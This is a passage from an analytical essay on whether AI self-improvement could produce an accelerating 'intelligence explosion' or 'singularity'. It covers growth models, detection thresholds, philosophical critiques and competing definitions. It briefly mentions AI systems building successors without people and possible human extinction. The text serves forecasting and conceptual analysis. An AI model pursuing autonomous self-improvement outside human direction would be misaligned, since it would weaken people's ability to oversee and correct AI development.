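The first of two reasons to be less sure of the negative result is that 9% is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful. If each of the first eight points had raised productivity by 2% and each of the last eight by 17%, the total gain would again be about fourfold, but the loop would by now have reached the threshold. The paper doesn't claim that this has happened, but it predicts that the gain per point is rising, just as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

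The value of *r* is also uncertain. The paper uses an estimate that software efficiency triples each year, but it cites Anson Ho's estimate of a tenfold annual increase. Ho's estimate would raise *r* to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to under 8% a point, which the estimated 9% would meet. The paper's main conclusion therefore depends on which estimate of software progress is right.

A rough check favours the lower estimate. Training compute has historically grown four- to fivefold a year, which adds 9 or 10 points a year to the index by the paper's conversion. If software efficiency triples each year, that adds another 7, for a total of 16 or 17, not far above the 14 to 15 that Epoch observes. If it improves tenfold, the total is about 25, so the higher estimate would fit only if training compute had almost stopped growing. That seems unlikely, but companies have published little about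 training compute since 2024.

The loop could also be weaker than it looks, because research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If inputs are growing that much faster and software is not improving faster too, *r* is lower than 1 and the threshold is higher.

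In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calculation "very loose". They consider several ways in which an acceleration could fizzle out, don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and conclude that an extended and rapid acceleration remains possible. That is a fair reading. The calculation is useful mainly because it identifies a number that somebody could measure without a theory of intelligence.

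### Spurts

An observer could also mistake a brief acceleration for a lasting one. Cunningham and colleagues describe what happens if AI can improve only some of the algorithms used to train a model. Suppose two processes each use half the computing power, and AI research keeps reducing the amount that one of them needs. Progress may speed up sharply at first, but even if that process eventually needed no computing power, the total would only halve. Gains are also limited when an algorithm is near its limit. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, research can at most double that.

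AI is likely to be most useful where checking a result takes little time or compute, as it does when speeding up a calculation. Judging a new network design is harder because it can require a large training run. The early gains may therefore come disproportionately from work where the possible improvements are soon used up.

An acceleration could also be confined to some abilities. The loop needs AI systems that are good at improving algorithms, and the same training might make them better at mathematics and programming without helping much in messier kinds of work. Coding benchmarks would then show an explosion that hardly appeared in economic statistics. According to the paper, however, such a system might discover a better way of learning, which would spread the gains. What to monitor therefore depends partly on which acceleration one is worried about.

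### What a finite record can show

Fast progress and self-reinforcing progress are hard to tell apart on a graph. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, similar to the one epidemiologists use for infections. The number compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. When it is above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next, and below 1 they die away. The number can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be rapid while it is still below 1.

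When AI's share of research labour reaches the 72% threshold, progress is no faster than it was the day before. The doubling time stops getting longer and begins to shorten, very slowly at first. Meanwhile, a competitor that buys more hardware each year than the year before might show a clear acceleration with almost no feedback from AI.

Divergence is difficult to recognise even in principle, because whether a quantity reaches infinity by a definite date depends on its growth at every level up to infinity, and data only cover a finite range. Progress could follow a perfect hyperbola through a thousandfold improvement and then stop or become exponential. A thousandfold improvement at a steady rate wouldn't rule out a later singularity either. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, local measurements can neither confirm nor exclude an explosion in this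 sense. He still counts returns above 1 as evidence for an explosion and returns below 1 as evidence against, but calls this evidence limited. It is weakest when returns are close to 1, because a small difference then changes the outcome and measurements of AI ability are too noisy to detect it.

Several uneventful years would be weak evidence against the feedback. Li and colleagues treat one published range for *r* as a probability distribution, which gives a 74% chance that *r* exceeds 1. If it does, their model is certain to diverge, but there is still a 15% chance that this takes more than five years and a 7% chance that it takes more than ten, because *r* might be only slightly above 1. These percentages illustrate the model and aren't a forecast.

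The claim that AI is raising the growth rate is easier to test, because it concerns an observable period.

### An ideal observer

Li and colleagues calculate how long that stretch has to be under conditions that favour the observer. In their model, software improves in separate steps of equal size that arrive at random moments. The observer sees each step arrive and has to decide whether steps keep coming at the same average rate, which makes growth exponential, or whether each step makes the next one come a little sooner. The observer must have at most a 5% chance of mistaking steady growth for acceleration, and at most a 5% chance of the opposite mistake.

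The number of improvements the observer needs is approximately

*n* = 3.19 ÷ *ℓ*^(2/3)

where *ℓ* measures how much each improvement speeds up the arrival of the next. With a growth exponent of 1.39, *ℓ* is 0.39 times the natural logarithm of the factor by which one improvement multiplies software efficiency. For improvements of 5%, that gives 0.39 × 0.0488 = 0.019, and *n* comes to about 45.

A single waiting time between improvements provides very little evidence, because improvements arrive irregularly under both hypotheses. But the hypotheses' predictions differ more with every improvement, so later waiting times are much more informative. Total evidence grows roughly with the cube of the number of improvements, so ten times as many improvements provide about a thousand times as much evidence.

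The table shows the results for Chan and colleagues' values, starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months. The 5% row comes from the formula, and the required improvements in the other rows are exact.

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average months until the decision | Pace by then, compared with the start | Average months left before the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 1.7 times | 10.1 |
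| 5% | 45 | 9.7 | 2.4 times | 7.1 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 3.1 times | 5.6 |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 | 11 times | 1.7 |

With improvements of 5%, the observer can decide after about ten of the model's 17 months, when software is nine times as efficient as at the start. The singularity in the last column won't happen, so a better deadline is the tenfold acceleration, which comes after about 15 months. That gives the observer roughly five months' warning.

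If each improvement doubles software efficiency, the observer gets no warning, because the pace has already passed ten times its starting value by the time the observer can decide. Smaller improvements give more warning because they provide more observations. Nobody knows which row is closest to real AI research, which includes many small refinements and occasional large advances such as the transformer.

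### Real observers

The ideal observer knows several things that a real one wouldn't, including the rate at which improvements arrived before any acceleration. Li and colleagues suggest, but have not proved, that an observer who had to estimate this rate from the same data would need about 1.6 times as many improvements. In the 5% case that means about 71, and the decision would come after twelve and a half months, less than three months before the tenfold mark.

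The observer also knows how strong the feedback would be if it existed. If the growth exponent were 1.1 instead of 1.39, telling the two hypotheses apart would take about 111 improvements of 5%. These would take 27 months and make software about 225 times as efficient. No fixed number of improvements is enough to detect feedback of every possible strength, because sufficiently weak feedback looks just like steady growth. A usable test therefore needs a stated minimum acceleration it is meant to detect.

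Improvements are also hard to count. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an AI model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. A count of discoveries could start from 722, 719 or 372, and mathematicians haven't yet independently checked most of the manuscripts. Improvements in AI research are harder to count, since a change that helps in a small experiment may do nothing in a large model.

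However, the ideal observer sees only the improvements as they arrive. A company also knows what it spent, how much of the work AI did and which experiments failed, so it might recognise an acceleration sooner.

Recognising an acceleration wouldn't make its timing predictable. In the version of the model where each improvement doubles efficiency, the time left before the singularity always averages 4.2 times the current doubling time, and in 90% of cases it is between 2.1 and 7.1 times. As progress speeds up, this range shrinks in months but not in proportion to the time left. If a response such as a new law takes twelve months to prepare, Li and colleagues calculate that people would have to start while the doubling time was still at least 5.6 months to have a 95% chance of being ready before the singularity. The model begins with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so under its assumptions even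 starting immediately would give them less than a 95% chance.

### Testing the four claims in time

It is already clear that AI contributes to AI research. It is harder to tell whether AI keeps the growth rate constant, because that depends on how fast progress would have been without AI, which a longer record of past progress doesn't reveal. A company could investigate this by randomly giving some research teams its newest model and others an older one, then comparing what they achieve over a few months. Cunningham and colleagues call for randomised trials like this, as well as experiments that vary how much labour and computing power teams get. AI labour would be cheaper to vary than human labour.

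The easiest of their suggestions to carry out is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. If managers expect little from more researchers alone but a lot from both together, hardware is the bottleneck, and more AI labour won't speed things up much. The answers would only be opinions, but from people whose job is to allocate researchers and computing power. Even a proper experiment can mislead, because one team can get more done by using hardware that other teams then have to do without, and the whole company can't do that at once.

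The claim that AI raises the growth rate can be tested in time under some conditions. If progress consists of many small improvements and the feedback is as strong as Chan and colleagues' values imply, company records could reveal the acceleration some months before it became tenfold. The records would need to include the date and size of each improvement and the growth of research inputs, so that an analyst could separate the effect of feedback from that of spending. Outsiders have almost none of this information. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much companies spend on running AI systems for research. Ord also proposes that companies report their generation times, because if each round of the feedback loop takes less time than the last, that is a sign of acceleration that doesn't depend on any scale of ability.

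If progress comes in a few large jumps instead, watching the curve gives no useful warning. Even a clear forecasting question about the curve has the same weakness, because the answer can be "yes" only after the acceleration has happened. For example, in August 2025 METR asked how likely it was that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among experienced forecasters. Measuring how much each new model adds to research, which currently relies on a staff survey, could give an earlier signal, because that number has to approach its threshold before the loop can sustain an acceleration.

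No data could confirm in advance that growth will become infinite. Waiting can refute such a claim only if it names a date. Von Foerster's, for example, will be refuted on 13 November 2026.

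## Whether "singularity" means anything outside the mathematics

Almost nobody who predicts a technological singularity expects a real quantity to become infinite, so critics have asked what the word still means without the infinity. A 2023 article in *Philosophy & Technology* addresses this question with a trilemma, an argument that gives an opponent three options and tries to show that all are bad.

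The author criticizes "singularitarianism", the view that a technological singularity will probably happen soon and that people should act now to make it good for humanity, or at least harmless. Its supporters must use the word "singularity" literally, metaphorically or without any meaning. If they use it literally, it refers to something that appears in equations but probably never in nature. If they use it metaphorically, the evidence fits a slowdown just as well. If the word has no meaning, neither does any claim that relies on it. The author concludes that we should give up the concept.

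### The literal sense

One of the article's examples is water circling a drain. A simple formula gives the water's speed as a constant divided by its distance from the centre, so the predicted speed is infinite at the centre, where the distance is zero. Physicists conclude that the formula leaves something out. The article argues that we should draw the same conclusion about an equation that predicts infinite machine intelligence.

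That is right, but the example also shows that little follows from it. If the water moves at 5 centimetres a second when it is 20 centimetres from the centre, the formula gives 50 centimetres a second at 2 centimetres. Water does speed up roughly like this on its way in, so someone can reject the infinite speed at the centre and still accept that the whirlpool is real.

Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics rule out infinity but argues that speed and intelligence might still go far beyond human levels in a short time. He thinks this is similar enough to a mathematical singularity for the name to be reasonable. One critic objects that Chalmers must choose between defending an infinity that will never happen and defending a metaphor.

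But "AI research will go ten times as fast within two years" is an ordinary claim about a rate, with no infinity or metaphor in it. The three options would be the only ones if we stretched "metaphorical" to cover every sense of "singularity" that doesn't involve an infinity, but the objection to the metaphorical sense would then have to work against all of those senses.

### The metaphorical sense

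The objection is aimed at one of them, the view of many believers that technological progress has been accelerating for a long time, that it will probably continue to do so for several more decades, and that by then it will have transformed our bodies and societies. The objection, which follows Modis, is that growth in nature follows an S-curve. A species multiplies until it fills its niche, and technology should eventually level off too. The data so far fit both an exponential and an S-curve, so they can't establish the believers' case.

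The data can't establish the S-curve either. The author first says that the data leave the question open, but ends by calling the singularity "probably downright false". The only justification for the change is a supposed natural law of S-shaped growth, which comes from the study of populations. Rabbits stop multiplying when they run out of grass, but that is no evidence of how good software can get. If the ceiling were a million times the present level, the S-curve would be only 0.1% below the exponential after a thousandfold improvement.

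The article also uses as evidence three historical series that fit hyperbolas becoming infinite between 2026 and 2029: von Foerster's population curve, Kurzweil's milestones and a similar series by the physicist Alexander Panov. The researcher Andrey Korotayev interprets these dates as turning points after which change will slow. He has a good case for population, whose growth rate has been falling for decades. The other two series depend on the choice of milestones, and none of the three measures AI research.

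A larger gap in the argument is that it treats the singularity as an extrapolation. The author finds it hard to imagine an equally influential argument that doesn't rest on past acceleration, but Good's feedback argument is one, and the article quotes it when discussing the literal sense. Good proposed a cause for future acceleration, so his argument requires neither a long record of past acceleration nor an infinity. Critics can argue, as Thorstad does, that the feedback is too weak.

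### Nonsense and unfalsifiability

By Popper's test, a theory is scientific only if it could in principle turn out to be false. The author argues that if the concept of a singularity is nonsensical, claims about it could not turn out to be false, so they would be pseudoscience. But Popper meant his test to separate science from other statements, many of which make sense. "Somewhere in the universe there is a planet made of gold" is clear, although no amount of searching could refute it.

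Some definitions of "singularity" are also easy to test. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects several dozen definitions of this and related terms. The economist William Nordhaus defines the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year. Robin Hanson, another economist, defines it as an overwhelming departure from earlier trends, and suggests that the world economy, which now doubles in about 15 years, might come to double in between a week and a month. Vinge wrote that if he was wrong, people would see computer hardware stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the work of designing it.

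The article compares Hanson to Humpty Dumpty, who told Alice that a word meant whatever he chose it to mean. Hanson counts the agricultural and industrial revolutions as earlier singularities, though he could have called them breaks with past trends. This is a reasonable complaint about the word, but it doesn't affect whether Hanson's prediction is true. The article also allows that machines might become more intelligent than people without a singularity. So does Walsh, who argued against runaway growth but, in the same paper, expected superhuman AI in 30 or 40 years.

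### Szabo's objection

In a 2011 blog post, the computer scientist Nick Szabo called "the Singularity" an incoherent and basically religious idea, though he accepted most of what its believers say about feedback. He wrote that computers have helped to improve later computers since at least the first compilers (programs that translate code into machine instructions) and the first circuit-design software. He agreed that the resulting growth might for a time be exponential or even super-exponential, and much faster than today's.

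One of his reasons is that computing requires particles, and even a civilisation that spread at the speed of light could only reach a volume that grows with the cube of time, which is slower than any exponential. This limit is real but remote. Sandberg gives a theoretical maximum of about 10^43 bits for the information in a one-kilogram object about a metre across. A 30-terabyte hard drive would have to double its capacity about 95 times to reach that maximum. Practical limits will come sooner, but we can't work out how soon from physics alone.

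Szabo also doubted that general intelligence exists. Machines had taken over arithmetic, accounting and typesetting one at a time, and he expected specialised machines to beat any general one in the market. That prediction has held up poorly, since companies now sell the same language model to programmers, lawyers and mathematicians. He was more accurate in predicting that machines would improve most in fields that a computer can simulate well. Current systems do improve fastest where a program can check their answers.

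The charge that belief in the singularity is religious rests partly on the capital letter in "Singularity", which is weak evidence, and partly on how people hold the belief. People tend to keep believing prophecies of the end of the world after the predicted dates pass. Chalmers lists several predicted dates for the singularity or something close to it, and two have passed. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a 1996 essay, expected a singularity by 2021. But Yudkowsky later marked the essay as obsolete and dropped the estimate, which is how people ought to treat a forecast they no longer believe. The comparison to religion would better fit someone who kept moving the date without changing the argument.

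Szabo mostly shows that "singularity" is a poor name for a period of fast growth. He doesn't show that the idea is incoherent in the strict sense, which would require one part of it to contradict another.

### Horizons and singularities

The limit to prediction is the sense of "singularity" most open to a charge of contradiction. Vinge reported that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set galactic empires millions of years ahead, too far off to need explaining, but now even an empire of a few planets seemed to belong to beings they couldn't imagine.

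People often explain this idea by comparing it to a black hole, but confuse the black hole's singularity with its event horizon. According to a newspaper summary quoted in ArtsJournal's *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are*, Vinge compared the technological singularity to "the singularity at the edge of a black hole". The edge of a black hole is its event horizon, and the singularity is deep inside, where general relativity predicts infinite curvature.

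Prediction fails for different reasons at the horizon and at the singularity. The theory still works at the horizon. Physicists can calculate what happens to an astronaut who falls in, and if the black hole is large enough, she notices nothing unusual as she crosses. But no signal she sends after crossing can reach the people outside. At the singularity, the theory breaks down, so nobody can use it to calculate what happens there.

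Vinge's "opaque wall" is closer to a black hole's singularity than to its horizon. A horizon blocks information, but no information reaches us from any future date, and people still make predictions by applying what they know about the world. Vinge claims that this knowledge will stop applying, as general relativity does at a singularity. Neither the horizon nor the singularity has anything to do with technology speeding up.

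Szabo objected that on this definition the stock market and the weather are permanent, rolling singularities. One of his readers replied that both are fairly predictable in other ways. Forecasters can't say whether it will rain in London a year from today, but they know that July will be warmer than January. So unpredictability is a matter of degree, and a claim about it is vague until somebody says what will become unpredictable.

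The limit on weather forecasts stays about two weeks ahead of us and moves forward as we do. Vinge's singularity puts the limit at a particular date, so we should be able to predict less far ahead as we approach it. This gives his claim some content, because if he is right, five-year forecasts about technology and society should be getting worse, and somebody could check this by scoring old ones.

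### Forecasting the end of forecasting

Vinge extrapolated the steady improvement of computer hardware by up to 37 years and concluded that minds greater than ours would probably exist by 2030, after which our models would be useless. It seems contradictory to treat the trend as reliable enough to predict that date but useless for predicting anything about the following year.

The best reply is that people can foresee that a model will fail without foreseeing what happens next. Suppose a river is rising by 10 centimetres an hour and is 60 centimetres below the top of its bank. A hydrologist can predict that it will overflow in about six hours, and that her simple model will then stop working because the water will spread through the town instead of rising. She may have no idea which streets will flood. Her predictions are consistent because she relies on the model only while it works, and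 Vinge's are consistent for the same reason.

But the hydrologist knows how high the bank is. Vinge's hardware trend gives only the timing, so he needs a separate reason to think that our models will fail when machines become more intelligent than people. The usual reason is that we can't predict the decisions of a mind greater than our own. For example, to predict the moves of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, you would have to play chess as well as it did.

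A beginner who plays Deep Blue can't predict its moves, but she can be almost certain that she will lose. Similarly, we might know something about where more intelligent machines would end up without being able to follow how they got there.

Vinge expects progress to be much faster after the singularity, considers human extinction possible, and says how to make the "best guesses" about the new world, so he doesn't really claim total ignorance. Describing that world is a contradiction only for someone who also says that nothing can be known about it. Total ignorance would also undermine the call to act now, because there would be no reason to prefer one action over another. Vinge comes close to this problem when he says that people can still set the initial conditions but that the right nudge may not be clear.

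### Three schools

The senses of "singularity" can also conflict. In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, Yudkowsky sorted the discussion into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than the past did | Change follows smooth curves, so we can predict when new technologies will arrive |
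| Event horizon | Minds greater than human will make the future stranger than most science fiction | The future after such minds appear is absolutely unpredictable |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can design still smarter ones | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, and progress surges until it hits physical limits |

Yudkowsky observes that the core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone might extend Moore's law to 2099, well past the arrival of machines more intelligent than people. That forecast is worthless if the future is absolutely unpredictable once such machines exist, and it is far too low if there is an intelligence explosion, because the machines would speed up the research behind the trend.

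This makes it risky to collect evidence for "the singularity" in general. A smooth trend in chips is evidence for the predictable curves of the first school, but not that machines will trigger a runaway. Criticisms also apply to particular schools. The trilemma's argument about S-curves is against accelerating change, while Szabo's argument about the stock market is against the event horizon.

One author can belong to more than one school without noticing. Vinge writes in one place that superhuman intelligence is the essence of the singularity, and in another that the essence is an "intellectual runaway". Superhuman intelligence could arrive without a runaway if the machines took a long time to design anything better than themselves.

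Yudkowsky also complains that many definitions of the singularity come without an argument, though a thesis needs premises and a conclusion. One older definition is the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it begins to slow down. He asks why that moment would be interesting apart from the definition.

### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers supplies both. He separates a loose sense of "singularity" (rapid change with unpredictable consequences) and a strict one (speed and intelligence going to infinity) from a core sense, which is Good's intelligence explosion with or without an infinity. His argument for a singularity in the core sense has three premises:

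1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human, which he calls AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++, which exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse.

Each premise has the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest, that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. The qualification doesn't make the argument trivial, because a machine's failed attempt to design a better one would not count as a defeater.

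The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument and complained, in a piece carried by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. Chalmers does define them in the published paper. A weaker version of the complaint still holds, because he defines AI++ as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, which assumes that we can measure distances between minds as well as rank them.

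The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If AI++ means 100 times human intelligence, and each generation of machines designs one that is 10% more intelligent, machines starting at human level reach AI++ in 49 generations. But if the gains start at 10% and halve each time, much as in Walsh's counterexample to Good, the machines never become even 22% more intelligent than the first one. The argument therefore requires sufficient gains to continue for a few dozen generations, regardless of what would happen after infinitely many.

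Chalmers can also make his argument without the word "intelligence". He supposes that some ability, such as programming, makes a system better at creating systems with more of that ability, and that a second ability, one we care about, rises with it. If people can build a system that programs better than they do, both abilities should rise sharply. How much this matters depends on which abilities are linked. Chalmers finds the link more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy.

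This is a good answer to the charge of nonsense. If the argument works without the words "singularity" and "intelligence", their vagueness can't be its flaw. But the argument's name suggests a faster change than its premises establish. In his later reply to critics, Chalmers defines a singularity as a rapid increase to superintelligence, yet "soon" in his premises can mean within decades. If each generation took a year and improved on the last by a steady 10%, the 49 generations would take 49 years, and the growth rate would never rise. To get a fast transition, Chalmers adds the assumption that AI+ would run on much faster hardware than the brain.

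### DeepMind's usage

In *From AGI to ASI* (June 2026), Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, instead keep the mathematical meaning, treating a singularity as a property of hyperbolic growth. They add that in natural, finite systems, frictions usually slow growth long before a singularity, producing an S-curve. They say nobody knows when those frictions would affect automated AI research.

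This usage is coherent, but it makes "Will there be a singularity?" an easy question with an uninteresting answer. The important question is how far growth would follow the hyperbola. The usage is also hard to maintain consistently. The paper cautions in a footnote that people commonly use the word for any rapid takeoff, including exponential ones. Yet in the sentence before that footnote, it attributes Kurzweil's two books about the singularity to the possibility of hyperbolic growth, although Kurzweil himself rejected infinite growth.

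Some economists avoid the problem by using labels that are unlikely to be mistaken for metaphors. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, whom Cunningham quotes, call a growth explosion "Type I" if growth rates rise without limit but stay finite at every moment, and "Type II" if output becomes infinite by some date.

### The replacements

Many researchers now prefer "intelligence explosion", which is a better image because real explosions stop when the fuel runs out. Chan and colleagues use the term for years of AI progress compressed into months. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* applies it to rapid, accelerating progress and distinguishes explosions by what AI has to improve: software alone, software and chip technology, or software, chip technology, and chip production. Showing that improving software alone is not enough therefore does not rule out the other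 two types.

"Intelligence explosion" now has the same problem as "singularity", the term it replaced, because *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reserves it for growth to infinity. A tenfold speed-up that later stalled would count as an intelligence explosion for Chan and colleagues but not for Cunningham and colleagues.

The meaning of "recursive self-improvement" is even less settled. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote that paper, explain in a note for METR that they decided not to use the phrase as a technical term because people define it so differently. Everyone agrees that it involves feedback from AI's capabilities to its improvement. Some people apply it to any such feedback, while others require the feedback to be strong enough for super-exponential growth. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, requires an AI system that can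 design and develop its successor entirely on its own.

The economists remark that, on the loosest definition, "recursive self-improvement" could describe nearly any technology since the dawn of humanity. Metal tools, for example, help people make better metal tools. The definitions also conflict when AI writes most of a company's code but people choose what to work on and progress continues at its usual rate. This is recursive self-improvement by the loosest definition but not by the other two.

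Clark uses the term in two ways. Cunningham quotes him distinguishing a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system designs its own successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies' productivity speeds up and the gains compound. Technical papers also use the same terms for different things. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that terms such as "self-refine" and "self-play" are used for fundamentally different goals, from a system that revises its own answers to one that does AI research.

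The word "self" is also misleading, because it suggests a single program that rewrites its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the improvement can come from an arrangement of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers. The paper adds "autonomous" when AI systems do much of the work with little human direction, and asks anyone who uses that term to specify where people are still involved.

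The phrase "without people" also needs explaining. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster whom Cunningham also quotes, distinguishes three milestones. At "adequacy", machines can barely keep a field going after all the people leave. At "parity", losing the machines would slow the field more than losing the people would. At "supremacy", the field would speed up if the people left.

Cunningham and colleagues chose "self-sustaining acceleration" instead, meaning a growth rate that rises without any growth in outside inputs. This is the most precise of the replacements, and it doesn't imply infinity or full automation. It also has no minimum size, so a rise in growth from 25% to 25.1% a year because of better software would qualify. The term excludes a tenfold speed-up that depended on buying more chips every year, although most people would care much more about that.

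People who use the term still have to say what is accelerating. If AI capabilities had a hard ceiling, software efficiency could keep accelerating after capabilities stopped improving.

| Term | What it commits the user to | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Singularity (Genewein and colleagues) | growth that becomes infinite by a date | how far real growth would follow the curve |
| Singularity (Vinge) | minds greater than human, and the failure of present models | which predictions fail, and how badly |
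| Singularity (Chalmers) | machines that design better machines until they far exceed people | whether anything becomes infinite |
| Intelligence explosion (Chan and colleagues) | years of AI progress in months, driven by AI | how long it lasts |
| Intelligence explosion (*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*) | infinite capabilities in finite time | whether people still take part |
| Recursive self-improvement (loosest use) | AI that helps to improve AI | whether progress speeds up |
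| Recursive self-improvement (Favaro and Clark) | AI that builds its successor without people | whether progress speeds up |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | a rising growth rate with constant outside inputs | how large it is and how long it lasts |

The most common mistake people make with these terms is confusing autonomy with acceleration. Under the growth equation, research can slow down even at a company that has automated all of it, and can speed up at one that keeps people in charge of every project. An AI system that designed its successor without human help would meet Favaro and Clark's definition, but we still wouldn't know whether designing the next successor would take more or less time.
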